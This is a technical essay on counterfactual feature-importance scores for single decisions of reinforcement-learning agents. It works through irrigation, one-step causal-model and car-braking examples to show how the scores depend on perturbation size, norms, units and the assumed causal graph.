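# Counterfactual feature weights for single decisions of a trained agent, and their dependence on perturbation and norm

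## How one decision becomes a set of feature weights

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the agent receives a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training makes the agent favour actions that lead to a large total reward. It produces a policy, the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action, which is now usually a neural network. A state consists of features, or state variables. Each feature is one number or component of what the agent observes, such as the speed of a car or the humidity of a field.

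Many of these methods also work with Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest Q-value.

Reading a neural network's parameters does not reveal why it chose a particular action in a particular state. The subfield that studies this problem is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. It lists 54 works that explain single actions through the features of the state. Of these, 32 produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the agent's choice, and another 15 use general-purpose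 tools first developed for classifiers.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, also ask why a policy selects a particular action in a given state, but for states that are short lists of numbers. They give each feature a number by changing that feature by a small amount, working out what the agent would have done, and recording how far the action moved. If the action moved a lot, the feature counts as important for that decision. Their running example is an agent that observes humidity, crop weight and solar radiation and decides each day how much to irrigate a crop. The example is small enough to check by hand, which makes it useful for seeing how much the final numbers depend on the agent and how much on the person doing the calculation.

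### The causal model and the counterfactual

In a real field, a change in humidity also alters how the crop grows, and the crop's weight in turn affects the irrigation. Wang and colleagues want their importance scores to include these indirect effects, so they need a structural causal model (SCM), which is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes and on unobserved influences. These unobserved influences are called noise, or exogenous variables.

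The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains interventions with the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone forces the flame down to 1 by some outside means. To represent this intervention, one replaces the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob is still at 3 because changes travel only from causes to effects.

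A counterfactual also requires the unobserved circumstances to stay as they were, because it concerns a particular occasion that has already happened. The standard procedure is to infer the noise from what happened, carry out the intervention, and recompute the outcome with the same noise. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) gives a numerical example in which X₃ equals 0.7 times X₁, plus 0.4 times X₂, plus noise. On the occasion in question, X₁ was 0.5, X₂ was 1 and X₃ was 1.5. The two causes account for 0.75 of X₃, so the noise must have been the remaining 0.75. Had X₂ been 2, X₃ would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

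Recovering the noise helps explain a single decision because an average over many cases can hide facts about that one. Pearl gives the example of a player who bets a dollar on a fair coin. Experiments would show that guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, so the choice of guess has no effect on average. But a player who has just won knows for certain that the other guess would have lost.

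Wang and colleagues condense the procedure into two steps. They first recover the noise from the observed state and action. Then they set one feature to its new value, s + δ, where δ is the perturbation size, recompute whatever that feature influences, and read off the action the agent would have taken. A counterfactual perturbation is a change carried through the model in this way, keeping the noise of the actual situation. A plain perturbation, which saliency methods use, changes one input of the policy and leaves the others unchanged. According to Wang and colleagues, the two coincide when the feature influences no other feature, the policy is deterministic and there is no noise.

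Calculating the weights requires an explicit structural causal model (SCM). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that any standard reinforcement-learning setting implicitly encodes an SCM, but someone still has to supply the explicit one. Wang and colleagues assume that the user already knows the causal graph, meaning which variables influence which. The graph has arrows between features at the same moment, from every feature to the action, and from one time step to the next. They then fit the model's equations to recorded behaviour. For the irrigation problem, they used a neural network with three layers of four units each, trained on 10,000 samples from 1,000 recorded runs.

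They also assume that noise is additive, so that each variable equals some function of its causes plus a noise term. The noise is then easy to recover, because it equals the observed value minus the function's value. In general, recovering the noise is much harder. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) describes it as an inverse problem and the most computationally intensive of the three steps. If several noise values fit the same observation, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the counterfactual action over them.

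If the fitted function is slightly wrong, however, subtraction leaves its error in the remainder, and the calculation then treats that error as a circumstance of that day. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect model biases the scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the broader point that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including exactly how noise enters it.

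The choice of calculation also depends on what the reader wants to know. In the irrigation example, the causal calculation gives a score to precipitation, which the policy never receives as an input, because rain raises humidity and the policy does receive humidity. That score is right for a farmer who wonders whether a dry morning led to the extra watering, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the controller uses. Wang and colleagues argue for the causal version because changing one feature alone can produce an impossible state, and a policy's output in such a state is poor evidence about the decision it actually made. That seems a fair argument against large plain perturbations, but it is weaker against tiny ones, and weaker still when the question is only about the policy's inputs.

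### The raw score

With the counterfactual action in hand, the score of Wang and colleagues is one line:

raw score of feature i = ‖ action after setting feature i to sᵢ + δ − actual action ‖ ÷ δ

The difference inside the bars is the response. Dividing it by δ gives a rate, which is how much the action changes per unit change in the feature. Wang and colleagues compute this rate once with a positive δ and once with a negative one and report the average, though they mention the larger of the two as an alternative. They call the result an importance vector. Its entries are better called "raw scores" until they are rescaled, so that "weight" can refer to the rescaled numbers.

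The double bars denote a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single size. Three norms are common. L1 adds up the absolute values, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and L∞ takes the largest absolute value. For the pair (3, −4) they give 7, 5 and 4. Wang and colleagues say only that the bars stand for a vector norm, "e.g., absolute-value norm". If an action is a single number, such as an amount of water, the choice makes no difference because all three norms reduce to the absolute value. The choice does matter for actions with several components and for policies that output a probability for each of several actions.

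The irrigation policy itself is not a neural network. Wang and colleagues wrote it down as a formula, which is what allows a check by hand:

I = (D² − 0.4H)(1.6C + 0.2) / 0.6

I is irrigation, D is radiation, H is humidity and C is crop weight. In the simulated field, the crop grows fastest when 0.4H + 0.6I equals D², so the ideal amount of water is (D² − 0.4H)/0.6. The other factor, 1.6C + 0.2, was added deliberately to make the policy suboptimal. It equals 1 when the crop weighs 0.5, so the agent waters too little below that weight and too much above it.

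Wang and colleagues explain the decision made at H = 0.12, C = 0.44 and D = 0.70. The first bracket is 0.49 − 0.048 = 0.442 and the second is 0.904, so irrigation is 0.666, which they report as 0.67. The ideal amount would have been about 0.74.

Each perturbation changes one variable by δ = 0.01 and holds the others fixed. Raising humidity from 0.12 to 0.13 lowers irrigation by 0.00603, and dividing the size of that change by 0.01 gives a raw score of about 0.60. Raising crop weight from 0.44 to 0.45 adds 0.0118, for a score of 1.18. Radiation is squared in the formula, so the upward step gives 2.12 and the downward step 2.09, for an average of 2.11. These scores come from perturbing the exact formula. Wang and colleagues plot scores from their fitted causal model, in which humidity and radiation also act through crop weight. They report that this indirect effect makes both variables' scores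 higher than those from the saliency method.

The norm removes the signs, so the scores don't show which features pushed today's irrigation amount up. More humidity means less irrigation and more radiation means more, but their scores of 0.60 and 2.11 are both positive. The scores are also rates of change at one point. They describe the effect of a small change in each feature, not how much each feature contributed to the 0.67. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) draws this distinction for linear models, where a feature's coefficient measures how the prediction responds to a slight change, and the coefficient times the feature's value is the amount the feature added to this prediction. A feature whose value is zero adds nothing, even if its coefficient is large.

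### From raw scores to weights

A score of 2.11 is hard to interpret on its own, so the scores are often rescaled. One option is to divide each score by the sum of all of them, which turns the scores into shares. *SMACE* (2021), a method for explaining decision systems that combine several models, does this with the absolute values of the contributions, because one model may predict a probability and another a sum of money, which puts their contributions on different scales. If every contribution is zero, the division would fail, so SMACE sets all weights to zero. Other options are to divide by the largest score or by the Euclidean length of the whole list. The sum, the largest score and the Euclidean length are the L1, L∞ and L2 norms defined earlier, here applied to the scores.

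| Feature | Raw score | Divided by sum (L1) | Divided by maximum (L∞) | Divided by length (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 0.60 | 0.155 | 0.286 | 0.242 |
| Crop weight | 1.18 | 0.303 | 0.559 | 0.473 |
| Radiation | 2.11 | 0.542 | 1 | 0.847 |

All the scores in one decision are divided by the same number, so their order and ratios stay the same. Radiation scores 3.5 times as high as humidity in every column, but the columns can give different impressions. In the column of shares, radiation accounts for a little over half of the decision and humidity for 15 per cent. On the L2 scale, radiation has a weight of 0.85, and a reader who takes this for a share will think radiation almost entirely determines the decision. L2 weights are not shares, because their squares add up to one, while the weights themselves add up to 1.56 here. A chart scaled by the maximum always gives the highest-scoring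 feature, here radiation, a full bar, even on a day when the agent barely reacts to anything.

Shares depend on how many features are listed. Adding a fourth feature with a non-zero score lowers the other three shares, even though the agent responds to those three features exactly as before. Dividing by the maximum score avoids this problem unless the new feature has the largest score.

Comparing two decisions raises a more serious problem. For the same day with a much younger crop (C = 0.10 instead of 0.44), the formula gives irrigation of 0.27. The raw scores for humidity and radiation fall to 0.24 and 0.84, because both effects are multiplied by 1.6C + 0.2. The score for crop weight stays at 1.18, because the formula is linear in C. The table gives each figure for the older crop and then for the younger one.

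| Feature | Raw score | Share within each decision | Divided by the highest score in both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 0.60 → 0.24 | 0.155 → 0.106 | 0.286 → 0.114 |
| Crop weight | 1.18 → 1.18 | 0.303 → 0.522 | 0.559 → 0.559 |
| Radiation | 2.11 → 0.84 | 0.542 → 0.372 | 1 → 0.398 |

The agent responds to crop weight exactly as strongly in both cases. Crop weight has a much larger share of the total response when the plants are young only because the other two features have less influence then. It is correct to say that "crop weight made up 52 per cent of the total response", but "crop weight became more important" is correct only in a relative sense that most readers will not have in mind.

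The last column divides every score by the highest score over all features and time steps, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a way to bring results from different perturbation sizes to a similar level. This also preserves comparisons between decisions, since every decision gets the same divisor. However, a single extreme score sets the scale for the whole run and can make the differences among ordinary decisions hard to see.

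The paper is not very clear about whether its scores are shares of a total. As an illustration rather than a result, Wang and colleagues say that the impact of humidity, crop weight and radiation on today's irrigation might be [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. These numbers add up to one, so readers would take them for percentages. But the formula does not make the scores add up to one, and in the worked decision they add up to 3.89. To get percentages, someone would have to divide each score by the total. The illustrated ratio is also unlikely in practice. With the other variables held fixed, humidity could score eight times as high as radiation only at a radiation of 0.025, which is close to darkness.

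### Units and ranges

Changing a feature's units can reorder the features, although normalisation never does. If the controller records crop weight in a unit ten times smaller, 0.44 becomes 4.4. If the policy's formula changes to match, with 0.16C instead of 1.6C, the agent waters exactly as before. But the same absolute δ of 0.01 is now a tenth of the previous physical change, so the raw score for crop weight drops from 1.18 to 0.118 and its share falls from 0.30 to about 0.04. Humidity's share rises to 0.21 and radiation's to 0.75, which moves crop weight from second to last.

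Changing the unit of one feature changes only that feature's raw score, even though the agent is the same. Dividing by the sum of the scores does not correct for this, because it only cancels units common to all of them. If irrigation were measured in litres instead of cubic metres, for example, every raw score would grow by the same factor and the shares would not change.

The raw score lacks a property that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls affine scale invariance. The paper explains it with temperature, which should receive the same attribution whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A degree Fahrenheit is a smaller step than a degree Celsius, so the raw score per degree Fahrenheit is only 56 per cent of the score per degree Celsius.

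The usual remedy is to express δ as a fraction of each feature's range. If crop weight runs from 0 to 1, a fraction of 0.01 means a step of 0.01. If the same weight is measured in the smaller unit and runs from 0 to 10, it means a step of 0.1. The physical change is the same in both cases, so the response is too. This works only if one divides by the fraction, 0.01, rather than by the step in the feature's own unit, which would undo the correction and bring back the 0.118. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 at the start avoids this mistake. Wang and colleagues seem to have done this, since they state their perturbation sizes relative to the range or "after normalization".

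The range of each feature is then also a choice. Radiation in the simulated field is a random number between 0 and 1, and humidity, a mixture of yesterday's humidity and today's rain, stays within the same limits. The range of crop weight is less clear. The growth equation adds at most 0.10 a day, and the 10,000 training samples from 1,000 runs imply runs of ten days, so a crop could gain at most 1.0 in a run and would normally gain less. If crop weight spanned less than about 0.51 in the recorded data, using that span as its range would lower its score below that of humidity.

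One can also divide by the standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, as in the standardisation that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* mentions. Humidity varies less than radiation because it averages over several days of rain, and the ratio between the two scores rises moderately, from 3.5 to about 4.8. The book also says that features should be uncorrelated if a coefficient is to be read as importance. That condition is doubtful in a field where humidity affects crop growth, whatever the units.

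Some methods avoid the unit problem by construction. Integrated gradients, for instance, takes the output's average slope with respect to each feature along a path from a reference state to the actual one, and multiplies it by the change in that feature. A smaller unit makes the slope smaller and the change larger, so their product stays the same. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applied the method to a model that predicts house values in Taipei from six features, and for the house it examined, the attributions were identical with and without normalised inputs.

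The drawback is that someone must choose the reference state. A crude version of the calculation for the irrigation decision sets each feature to zero in turn. Irrigation then moves by 0.07 for humidity, 0.52 for crop weight and 0.74 for radiation, which gives shares of 0.05, 0.39 and 0.56. These shares do not depend on the size of the unit, but they do depend on zero being a sensible point of comparison. A humidity of 0.12 is already so close to zero that humidity can hardly score at all. In simulation studies, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that the reference value can change the size of a feature's relevance, and therefore the ranking of features for an individual case. The raw score of Wang and colleagues has the advantage of needing no reference state, but it depends on δ and on the units.

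Wang and colleagues give two values for δ. They state a perturbation of 0.1 of each variable's range in the appendix on the irrigation problem, but write in the appendix on sensitivity that their experiments use 0.01 of the range for continuous features. The journal version, *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning* in *Applied Intelligence*, also contains both values. Because Wang and colleagues warn against comparing importance vectors from different perturbation sizes, anyone trying to reproduce their irrigation chart would need to know which value applies.

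The size of δ doesn't affect the scores for this decision, at least with the other variables held fixed. Humidity and crop weight enter the formula linearly, so their scores are the same for any δ. Radiation enters as a square, so an upward step of 0.1 gives 2.26 and one of 0.01 gives 2.12. The downward step errs by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average is 2.11 for both step sizes. If Wang and colleagues had reported the larger of the two directions, an alternative they mention, the radiation score would depend on δ. The errors cancel because the policy is smooth and nearly linear, and they might not for a policy that jumps from one action to another at a threshold.

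So far the calculation has used a norm in two places, to measure the change in the output and to supply the divisor for normalisation. A norm can also measure the distance between states. Saulières describes methods that search for a counterfactual state, close to the actual one, in which the agent would have acted differently. Defining "close" requires choosing a norm over features that may be in quite different units. Recording crop weight in a unit ten times smaller would make every change in it count as ten times as large. A search for the nearest such state would then tend to leave crop weight unchanged, and the feature would again drop out of the explanation because of its unit.

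## A one-step decision with known equations

The causal scores that Wang and colleagues report for irrigation come from a fitted model, so errors in the fit may have shaped them. Their paper also contains a smaller example in which Wang and colleagues write out every equation, so the correct scores follow by algebra. An agent makes a single decision from three features. With the constants filled in, the equations are:

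S₁ = U₁

S₂ = 2S₁ + U₂

S₃ = −V + U₃

A = S₁ − 2S₂² + 3S₃ + Uₐ

A is the action, and the U terms are noise drawn from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V is an observed variable outside the state. It is also pure noise and affects the action only through S₃. In this decision, U₂ is −0.14, Uₐ is −0.23, and the state is S₁ = 0.50, S₂ = 0.86 and S₃ = −0.88.

Both the preprint and the journal version give the action as 3.83. The paper's constants give 0.50 − 1.48 − 2.64 − 0.23 = −3.85, so the printed value is missing a minus sign, and the remaining difference is rounding. The error doesn't affect the score if both actions are calculated from the equations. Subtracting the printed 3.83 from a counterfactual action, however, would give a difference of about 7.7 and, with δ = 0.01, a raw score of about 770 for every feature.

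### Direct and total effects

A plain perturbation raises S₁ by δ and holds S₂ at 0.86. The action rises by δ, so the raw score is 1 for any δ.

A counterfactual perturbation keeps the noise U₂ at −0.14 and lets S₂ change, so S₂ rises by 2δ. This changes the term −2S₂² by −6.88δ − 8δ². Adding the direct increase of δ gives a total change in the action of −5.88δ − 8δ², and the raw score is 5.88 + 8δ.

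S₂ and S₃ influence nothing except the action, so both kinds of perturbation give them the same scores, 3.44 + 2δ for S₂ and 3 for S₃. Dividing by the sum over the three features gives these weights:

| δ | Counterfactual: S₁ / S₂ / S₃ | Plain: S₁ / S₂ / S₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.48 / 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.46 / 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 / 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.48 / 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.62 / 0.24 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.58 / 0.32 |

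Even at the smallest step, S₁ moves from last place to first when its effect through S₂ is included. The policy, the state and the norm are the same in both columns.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) restates Pearl's definitions of these causal quantities. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause goes from a reference value to a new one. The natural direct effect is the change when the cause takes its new value but the intermediate variable (here S₂) keeps the value it would have had at the reference. The natural indirect effect is the change when the cause stays at the reference but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had under the new one. In the example, the direct effect is δ and the indirect effect is −6.88δ − 8δ². They sum to the total effect because the policy adds its S₁ and S₂ terms. In the irrigation formula, which multiplies humidity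 by crop weight, they generally would not sum to the total.

The direct and indirect effects of S₁ have opposite signs, which the norm doesn't show. The counterfactual score can therefore be smaller than the plain score, even though Wang and colleagues describe it as capturing an additional causal chain. If U₂ had been −0.875, an ordinary draw from this distribution, S₂ would have been 0.125 and the two effects would have cancelled for small steps. The counterfactual score of S₁ at δ = 0.01 would then be 0.08, while the plain score would still be 1. So a policy can depend on a feature whose counterfactual score is near zero.

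For small steps, the total effect of S₁ per unit is −7 − 8U₂. The average over all possible values of U₂ is −7, but the effect at the actual value of −0.14 is −5.88. Recovering the noise therefore adds a correction of 1.12 that is specific to this occasion.

The counterfactual weights also count some influence twice. The term −2S₂² contributes to the scores of both S₂ and S₁. V's raw score of 3 comes entirely through S₃, which already has a score of 3. Listing V as a fourth variable would lower the weight of S₁ at δ = 0.01 from 0.48 to 0.39. Each weight is a share of the summed scores, and that sum does not correspond to any total change in the action.

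### The size and direction of the step

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and higher-order terms, explains how the scores depend on δ. If f(s) is the action as a function of one feature, then

[f(s + δ) − f(s)] ÷ δ = f′(s) + ½ f″(s) δ + …

The slope f′ does not depend on the step δ, but the curvature f″ adds a term proportional to δ. Under a counterfactual perturbation of S₁, the slope is −5.88 and half the curvature is −8. For S₂, the values are −3.44 and −2. There are no higher-order terms because the policy contains no powers above the square. The score for S₁ depends on δ four times as strongly as the score for S₂, because a step of δ in S₁ moves S₂ by 2δ, which is then squared. S₃ enters linearly, so its raw score stays at 3, but its weight falls from 0.24 to 0.13 as δ increases because the other two scores grow.

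Wang and colleagues recommend making δ as small as is computationally feasible, which brings the score close to the slope. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue instead for choosing a step that matters to the reader and reporting the change in the output without dividing by the step. They point out that people read a slope as the effect of a one-unit change, and that this can be badly wrong on a curved function. Here the slope is −5.88, but raising S₁ by one unit would lower the action by 13.88.

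They mention a feature's standard deviation as one step size. In this example the standard deviations are 1 for S₁, about 2.24 for S₂ and about 1.41 for S₃. Upward steps of those sizes move the action by 13.9, 17.7 and 4.2, which puts S₂ ahead of S₁ even with the indirect effect included. The order changes partly because of units and ranges, as before, and partly because S₂ now takes a much longer step along a curve.

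A single figure for a long step doesn't show how the function changes along the way. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, which compares the function with the straight line between the two end points and equals 1 if the function is straight. According to *fmeffects* (2023), a paper on a software package for the method, a negative value means that even the function's average over the step describes it better than the line does. For counterfactual steps in S₁, the measure is 0.99 for an upward step of δ = 0.1, 0.87 for an upward step of δ = 1, and −1.92 for a downward step of δ = 1.

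The downward step does so badly because the action turns around. As S₁ falls, the action first rises, then comes back, and at a step of 0.735 it is exactly where it began. These are the raw scores of S₁ for different treatments of direction:

| δ | Upward step | Downward step | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.96 | 5.80 | 5.88 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | 6.68 | 5.08 | 5.88 | 6.68 |
| 0.735 | 11.76 | 0 | 5.88 | 11.76 |
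| 1 | 13.88 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 13.88 |

With only downward steps of 0.735, S₁ would appear irrelevant. With downward steps of 1, the weights would be 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46, and S₃ would rank first.

Averaging the scores from the two directions removes the dependence on δ up to δ = 0.735, because the curvature adds 8δ to one score and subtracts 8δ from the other. Beyond that, the downward response changes sign, the norm makes it positive again, and the average becomes 8δ. Subtracting the downward action from the upward one, dividing by 2δ and only then applying the norm would give 5.88 at every δ. Scholbeck and colleagues call this a central difference and note that people often use it to approximate slopes. It is exact here because the policy is quadratic. In general its error shrinks with the square of δ, but the expansion behind that estimate does not apply to a policy that jumps at a threshold.

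Taking the maximum keeps the linear term because the maximum always occurs in the direction where slope and curvature reinforce each other. For this decision, that is the upward step.

Wang and colleagues plot the score of S₁ against δ to illustrate that the score sometimes depends on the perturbation size. They report that it grows linearly, while the plain score stays constant. Their usual average over both directions would have removed this dependence for δ up to 0.735, so the plot seems to come from an upward step alone, or from the maximum, which gives the same result here.

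### Whether to count indirect effects

Neither direction settles whether S₁ should have a weight of 0.48 or 0.13. Wang and colleagues would choose 0.48, because a real change in S₁ would also change S₂, and holding S₂ fixed can create an invalid state.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, make a similar case for another family of scores. Shapley values divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is what it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be introduced. In one example, season affects temperature, temperature affects bicycle rentals, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. If the calculation ignores the link between season and temperature, a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter get the same explanation, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn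 and mild for winter. Heskes and colleagues think people want explanations that reflect this difference, and that root causes such as genetic markers should not drop out of an explanation because they act through something else.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the features of the real object from the inputs of the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but one can change an input without changing the object, and the output responds to the input. In their example, a model has two binary inputs that are always equal in the data, but it reads only the first. Shapley values based on conditional averages (the model's average prediction for cases where a feature has a given value) still give credit to the second input, because its value reveals the first. Janzing and colleagues are criticizing conditional averages,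 not causal graphs, but their distinction also applies to the work of Wang and colleagues. The plain score of 1 correctly describes how the policy uses S₁ as an input.

The plain method sets one input, holds the others fixed, and observes what the policy does. This experiment on the policy measures the input's direct causal effect. Wang and colleagues call the method "associational", but that label understates what it measures, because the method does not use correlations between features.

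The argument about invalid states is also weaker in the one-step example, because no state there is impossible. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland raised the same objection to Janzing's position, arguing that changing inputs independently evaluates a model at points that the data never reach and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. In the example, raising S₁ to 0.51 with S₂ still at 0.86 requires U₂ to be −0.16 instead of −0.14, which is almost as likely. At δ = 1, U₂ must be −2.14, which is unusual, but draws at least that low occur in about 1.6 per cent of cases.

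The counterfactual method also produces such states. When it perturbs S₂, it leaves S₁ unchanged, because changing an effect does not change its cause. The policy therefore receives the same inputs as under a plain perturbation. If S₂ were twice S₁ with no noise, those inputs could never occur together in operation. Following the causal model thus avoids invalid states when the method perturbs a cause, but not when it perturbs that cause's effect.

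As in the irrigation example, the choice of score depends on which change the reader has in mind. If S₁ comes from a sensor that reads too high, S₂ stays the same and the action rises slightly, as the plain score describes. If the physical quantity behind S₁ rises, S₂ changes with it and the action falls sharply. An engineer using only the counterfactual raw score, 5.88 instead of 1, would overestimate the effect of a small sensor error almost sixfold and, if the score included its sign, would also expect the action to change in the wrong direction.

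*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values. Values computed by changing inputs independently were better for finding changes that alter a model's prediction. In a gene-expression study that aimed to discover which features mattered, values that accounted for correlations between features identified more of the important ones from a model that used few features. The two methods give the same values when the features are independent.

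The plain score seems the better default for explaining what a policy's output depends on. The counterfactual score adds useful information about the world around the policy, but it is easier to interpret when split into direct and indirect parts, as Heskes and colleagues do for their Shapley values. For S₁ and a small step, the split is +1 directly and −6.88 through S₂, which is much more informative than a single score of 5.88.

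### What the causal model must get right

The plain scores require only the policy. The counterfactual scores also require the direction of every arrow between features, and data may not reveal it. In the one-step example, S₂ equals 2S₁ plus normally distributed noise. The equation S₁ = 0.4S₂ plus a different, smaller noise term produces exactly the same distribution of the two features, and so does a suitable hidden common cause with no arrow between them. The weights for an upward step of 0.01 differ:

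| Assumed relation | Raw scores: S₁ / S₂ / S₃ | Weights: S₁ / S₂ / S₃ |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ influences S₂ | 5.96 / 3.46 / 3 | 0.48 / 0.28 / 0.24 |
| S₂ influences S₁ | 1 / 3.06 / 3 | 0.14 / 0.43 / 0.42 |
| Hidden common cause | 1 / 3.46 / 3 | 0.13 / 0.46 / 0.40 |

S₁ ranks first under one graph and last under the other two, and no amount of recorded behaviour would show which graph is correct. Heskes and colleagues make the same point with four causal structures that share one distribution of the features but call for different explanations. For users who do not know the graph, Wang and colleagues suggest algorithms that could learn it from data, but those algorithms rely on properties that this example lacks, such as non-Gaussian noise or nonlinear relations between features. Identifying the graph here would take background knowledge or an experiment on the environment.

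The score also depends on the form of the noise. If U₂ scaled S₂ instead of adding to it, S₂ would be a random multiple of S₁, in this case 0.86 ÷ 0.50 = 1.72. A small increase in S₁ would then raise S₂ by 1.72 times as much rather than twice as much, and the score of S₁ would be 4.92 instead of 5.88. Data could help distinguish the two forms, because multiplicative noise makes S₂ spread out more as S₁ moves away from zero. Wang and colleagues say that additive noise is not essential to their method and propose a generative neural network for other cases, but their calculations use the additive form. Noise in the action does not affect the score in this example, because Uₐ appears in both actions and cancels.

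Even with the right graph and the right kind of noise, the fitted coefficients can be wrong. If a fit gives 1.8 where the true coefficient is 2, the score of S₁ for small steps falls from 5.88 to 5.19, so a 10 per cent error in the coefficient becomes a 12 per cent error in the score. The relative error would be far larger when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled.

Wang and colleagues fit an equation for the action to recorded behaviour, although they assume that the policy is available. This seems to add an avoidable source of error, because a fitted policy can misattribute influence in a way that the real one can't. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study when changing one input of a fitted model reveals a direct cause in the system that the model represents. They prove that the average effect of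 changing an input is non-zero exactly for the direct causes, provided that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data, the data reflect the causal graph, no relevant variable is missing and no input is a consequence of the outcome. If a direct cause is missing, an observed variable that influences it can show a non-zero effect in its place.

That distortion can be large in the one-step example. If the records left out S₂, the best prediction of the action from S₁ and S₃ would have a slope of −7 with respect to S₁ at this state. A plain perturbation of that fitted model would give S₁ a score of about 7, although the real policy's direct response to S₁ is 1. Running the actual policy on the counterfactual state would avoid this error, and only the relations between the features would have to be learned.

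Longer steps make any part of the calculation that is still fitted to data less reliable. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, on a noisy square function between −5 and 5. Steps of 1 that started above 4 left the training range, and the estimated effects became erratic. The counterfactual method has an advantage here because it moves S₂ along with S₁, which keeps the pair closer to combinations that occur in the data.

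As a partial remedy for imperfect models, Wang and colleagues suggest attaching a measure of confidence to the explanation that separates randomness in the environment from ignorance about the model. They leave this to future work. The measure would help when a coefficient is estimated as 1.8 but should be 2, since more data would narrow the estimate. It would help with a reversed arrow between S₁ and S₂ only if the calculation also compared different graphs, because a model with the wrong arrow can fit the data perfectly.

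## A car that brakes at a threshold

For the smooth policies so far, the raw score approaches a slope as the perturbation shrinks. Wang and colleagues also apply their method to a policy that has no useful slope. A car starts from rest and must reach an endpoint as fast as possible, stopping there to avoid a collision. It observes its velocity V, the distance travelled X and the distance remaining D. Its action is an acceleration between −e and e.

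The fastest solution is to accelerate as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible, which engineers call bang-bang control. A car that brakes at rate e from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2e) to stop. The policy therefore switches when the remaining distance has fallen to the stopping distance from top speed:

A = e if D > v_max²/(2e), and A = −e otherwise

Wang and colleagues print this inequality reversed in both the preprint and the journal version, although their text describes the behaviour given here. Under the printed rule, the car would back away from the start and never reach the threshold, and every score in the run would be zero. They report non-zero scores, which must come from the correct rule.

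The threshold is a fixed distance, so the policy never uses the car's velocity. The policy works only if the car is at top speed when it reaches the threshold. At half that speed, it would stop after a quarter of the remaining distance. A rule that compared D with V²/(2e) would work at any speed, and velocity would then have a non-zero score near the switch.

### Dividing a jump by the perturbation size

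Suppose the car is still accelerating and D is above the threshold by less than δ. Lowering D by δ crosses the threshold and changes the action from e to −e, so the response is 2e and the raw score for this direction is 2e/δ. Raising D by δ doesn't change the action, so the score for that direction is 0. The average of the two scores is e/δ. When D is below the threshold by less than δ, only raising D changes the action, and the average is again e/δ. When D is more than δ from the threshold, both scores are 0.

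Halving δ therefore doubles the peak and halves the stretch of road on which the score is above zero, so the score has no stable limit as δ shrinks. The gradient doesn't help either, because it is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Scholbeck and colleagues describe the same problem for models built from decision trees. The output of these models is constant between jumps, so the derivative is zero for most observations, and only a large enough step crosses a jump.

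In the run that Wang and colleagues report, the scores for current distance travelled, current distance remaining and the previous step's distance travelled all peak at 0.502 between time steps 303 and 322, around when the car starts to brake. The score for current velocity is zero throughout. The table extends these figures to other perturbation sizes, on the assumption that the car covers about the same distance in each step near the switch.

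| Perturbation size | Peak score | Steps with a non-zero score | Sum of scores over the run | Score at step 306, divided by the run's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.251 | 293–332 | 10.04 | 1 |
| As reported | 0.502 | 303–322 | 10.04 | 1 |
| Half | 1.004 | 308–317 | 10.04 | 0 |
| One tenth | 5.02 | 312–313 | 10.04 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues observe both effects in their sensitivity analysis. A larger δ gives more steps with a non-zero score and a lower peak. The two effects cancel, so the sum over the run stays the same, and one could compare the run's average score across perturbation sizes. But that average doesn't help explain a single decision. At a hundredth of the reported size, the window would be a fifth of a time step wide, and most runs would have no decision inside it.

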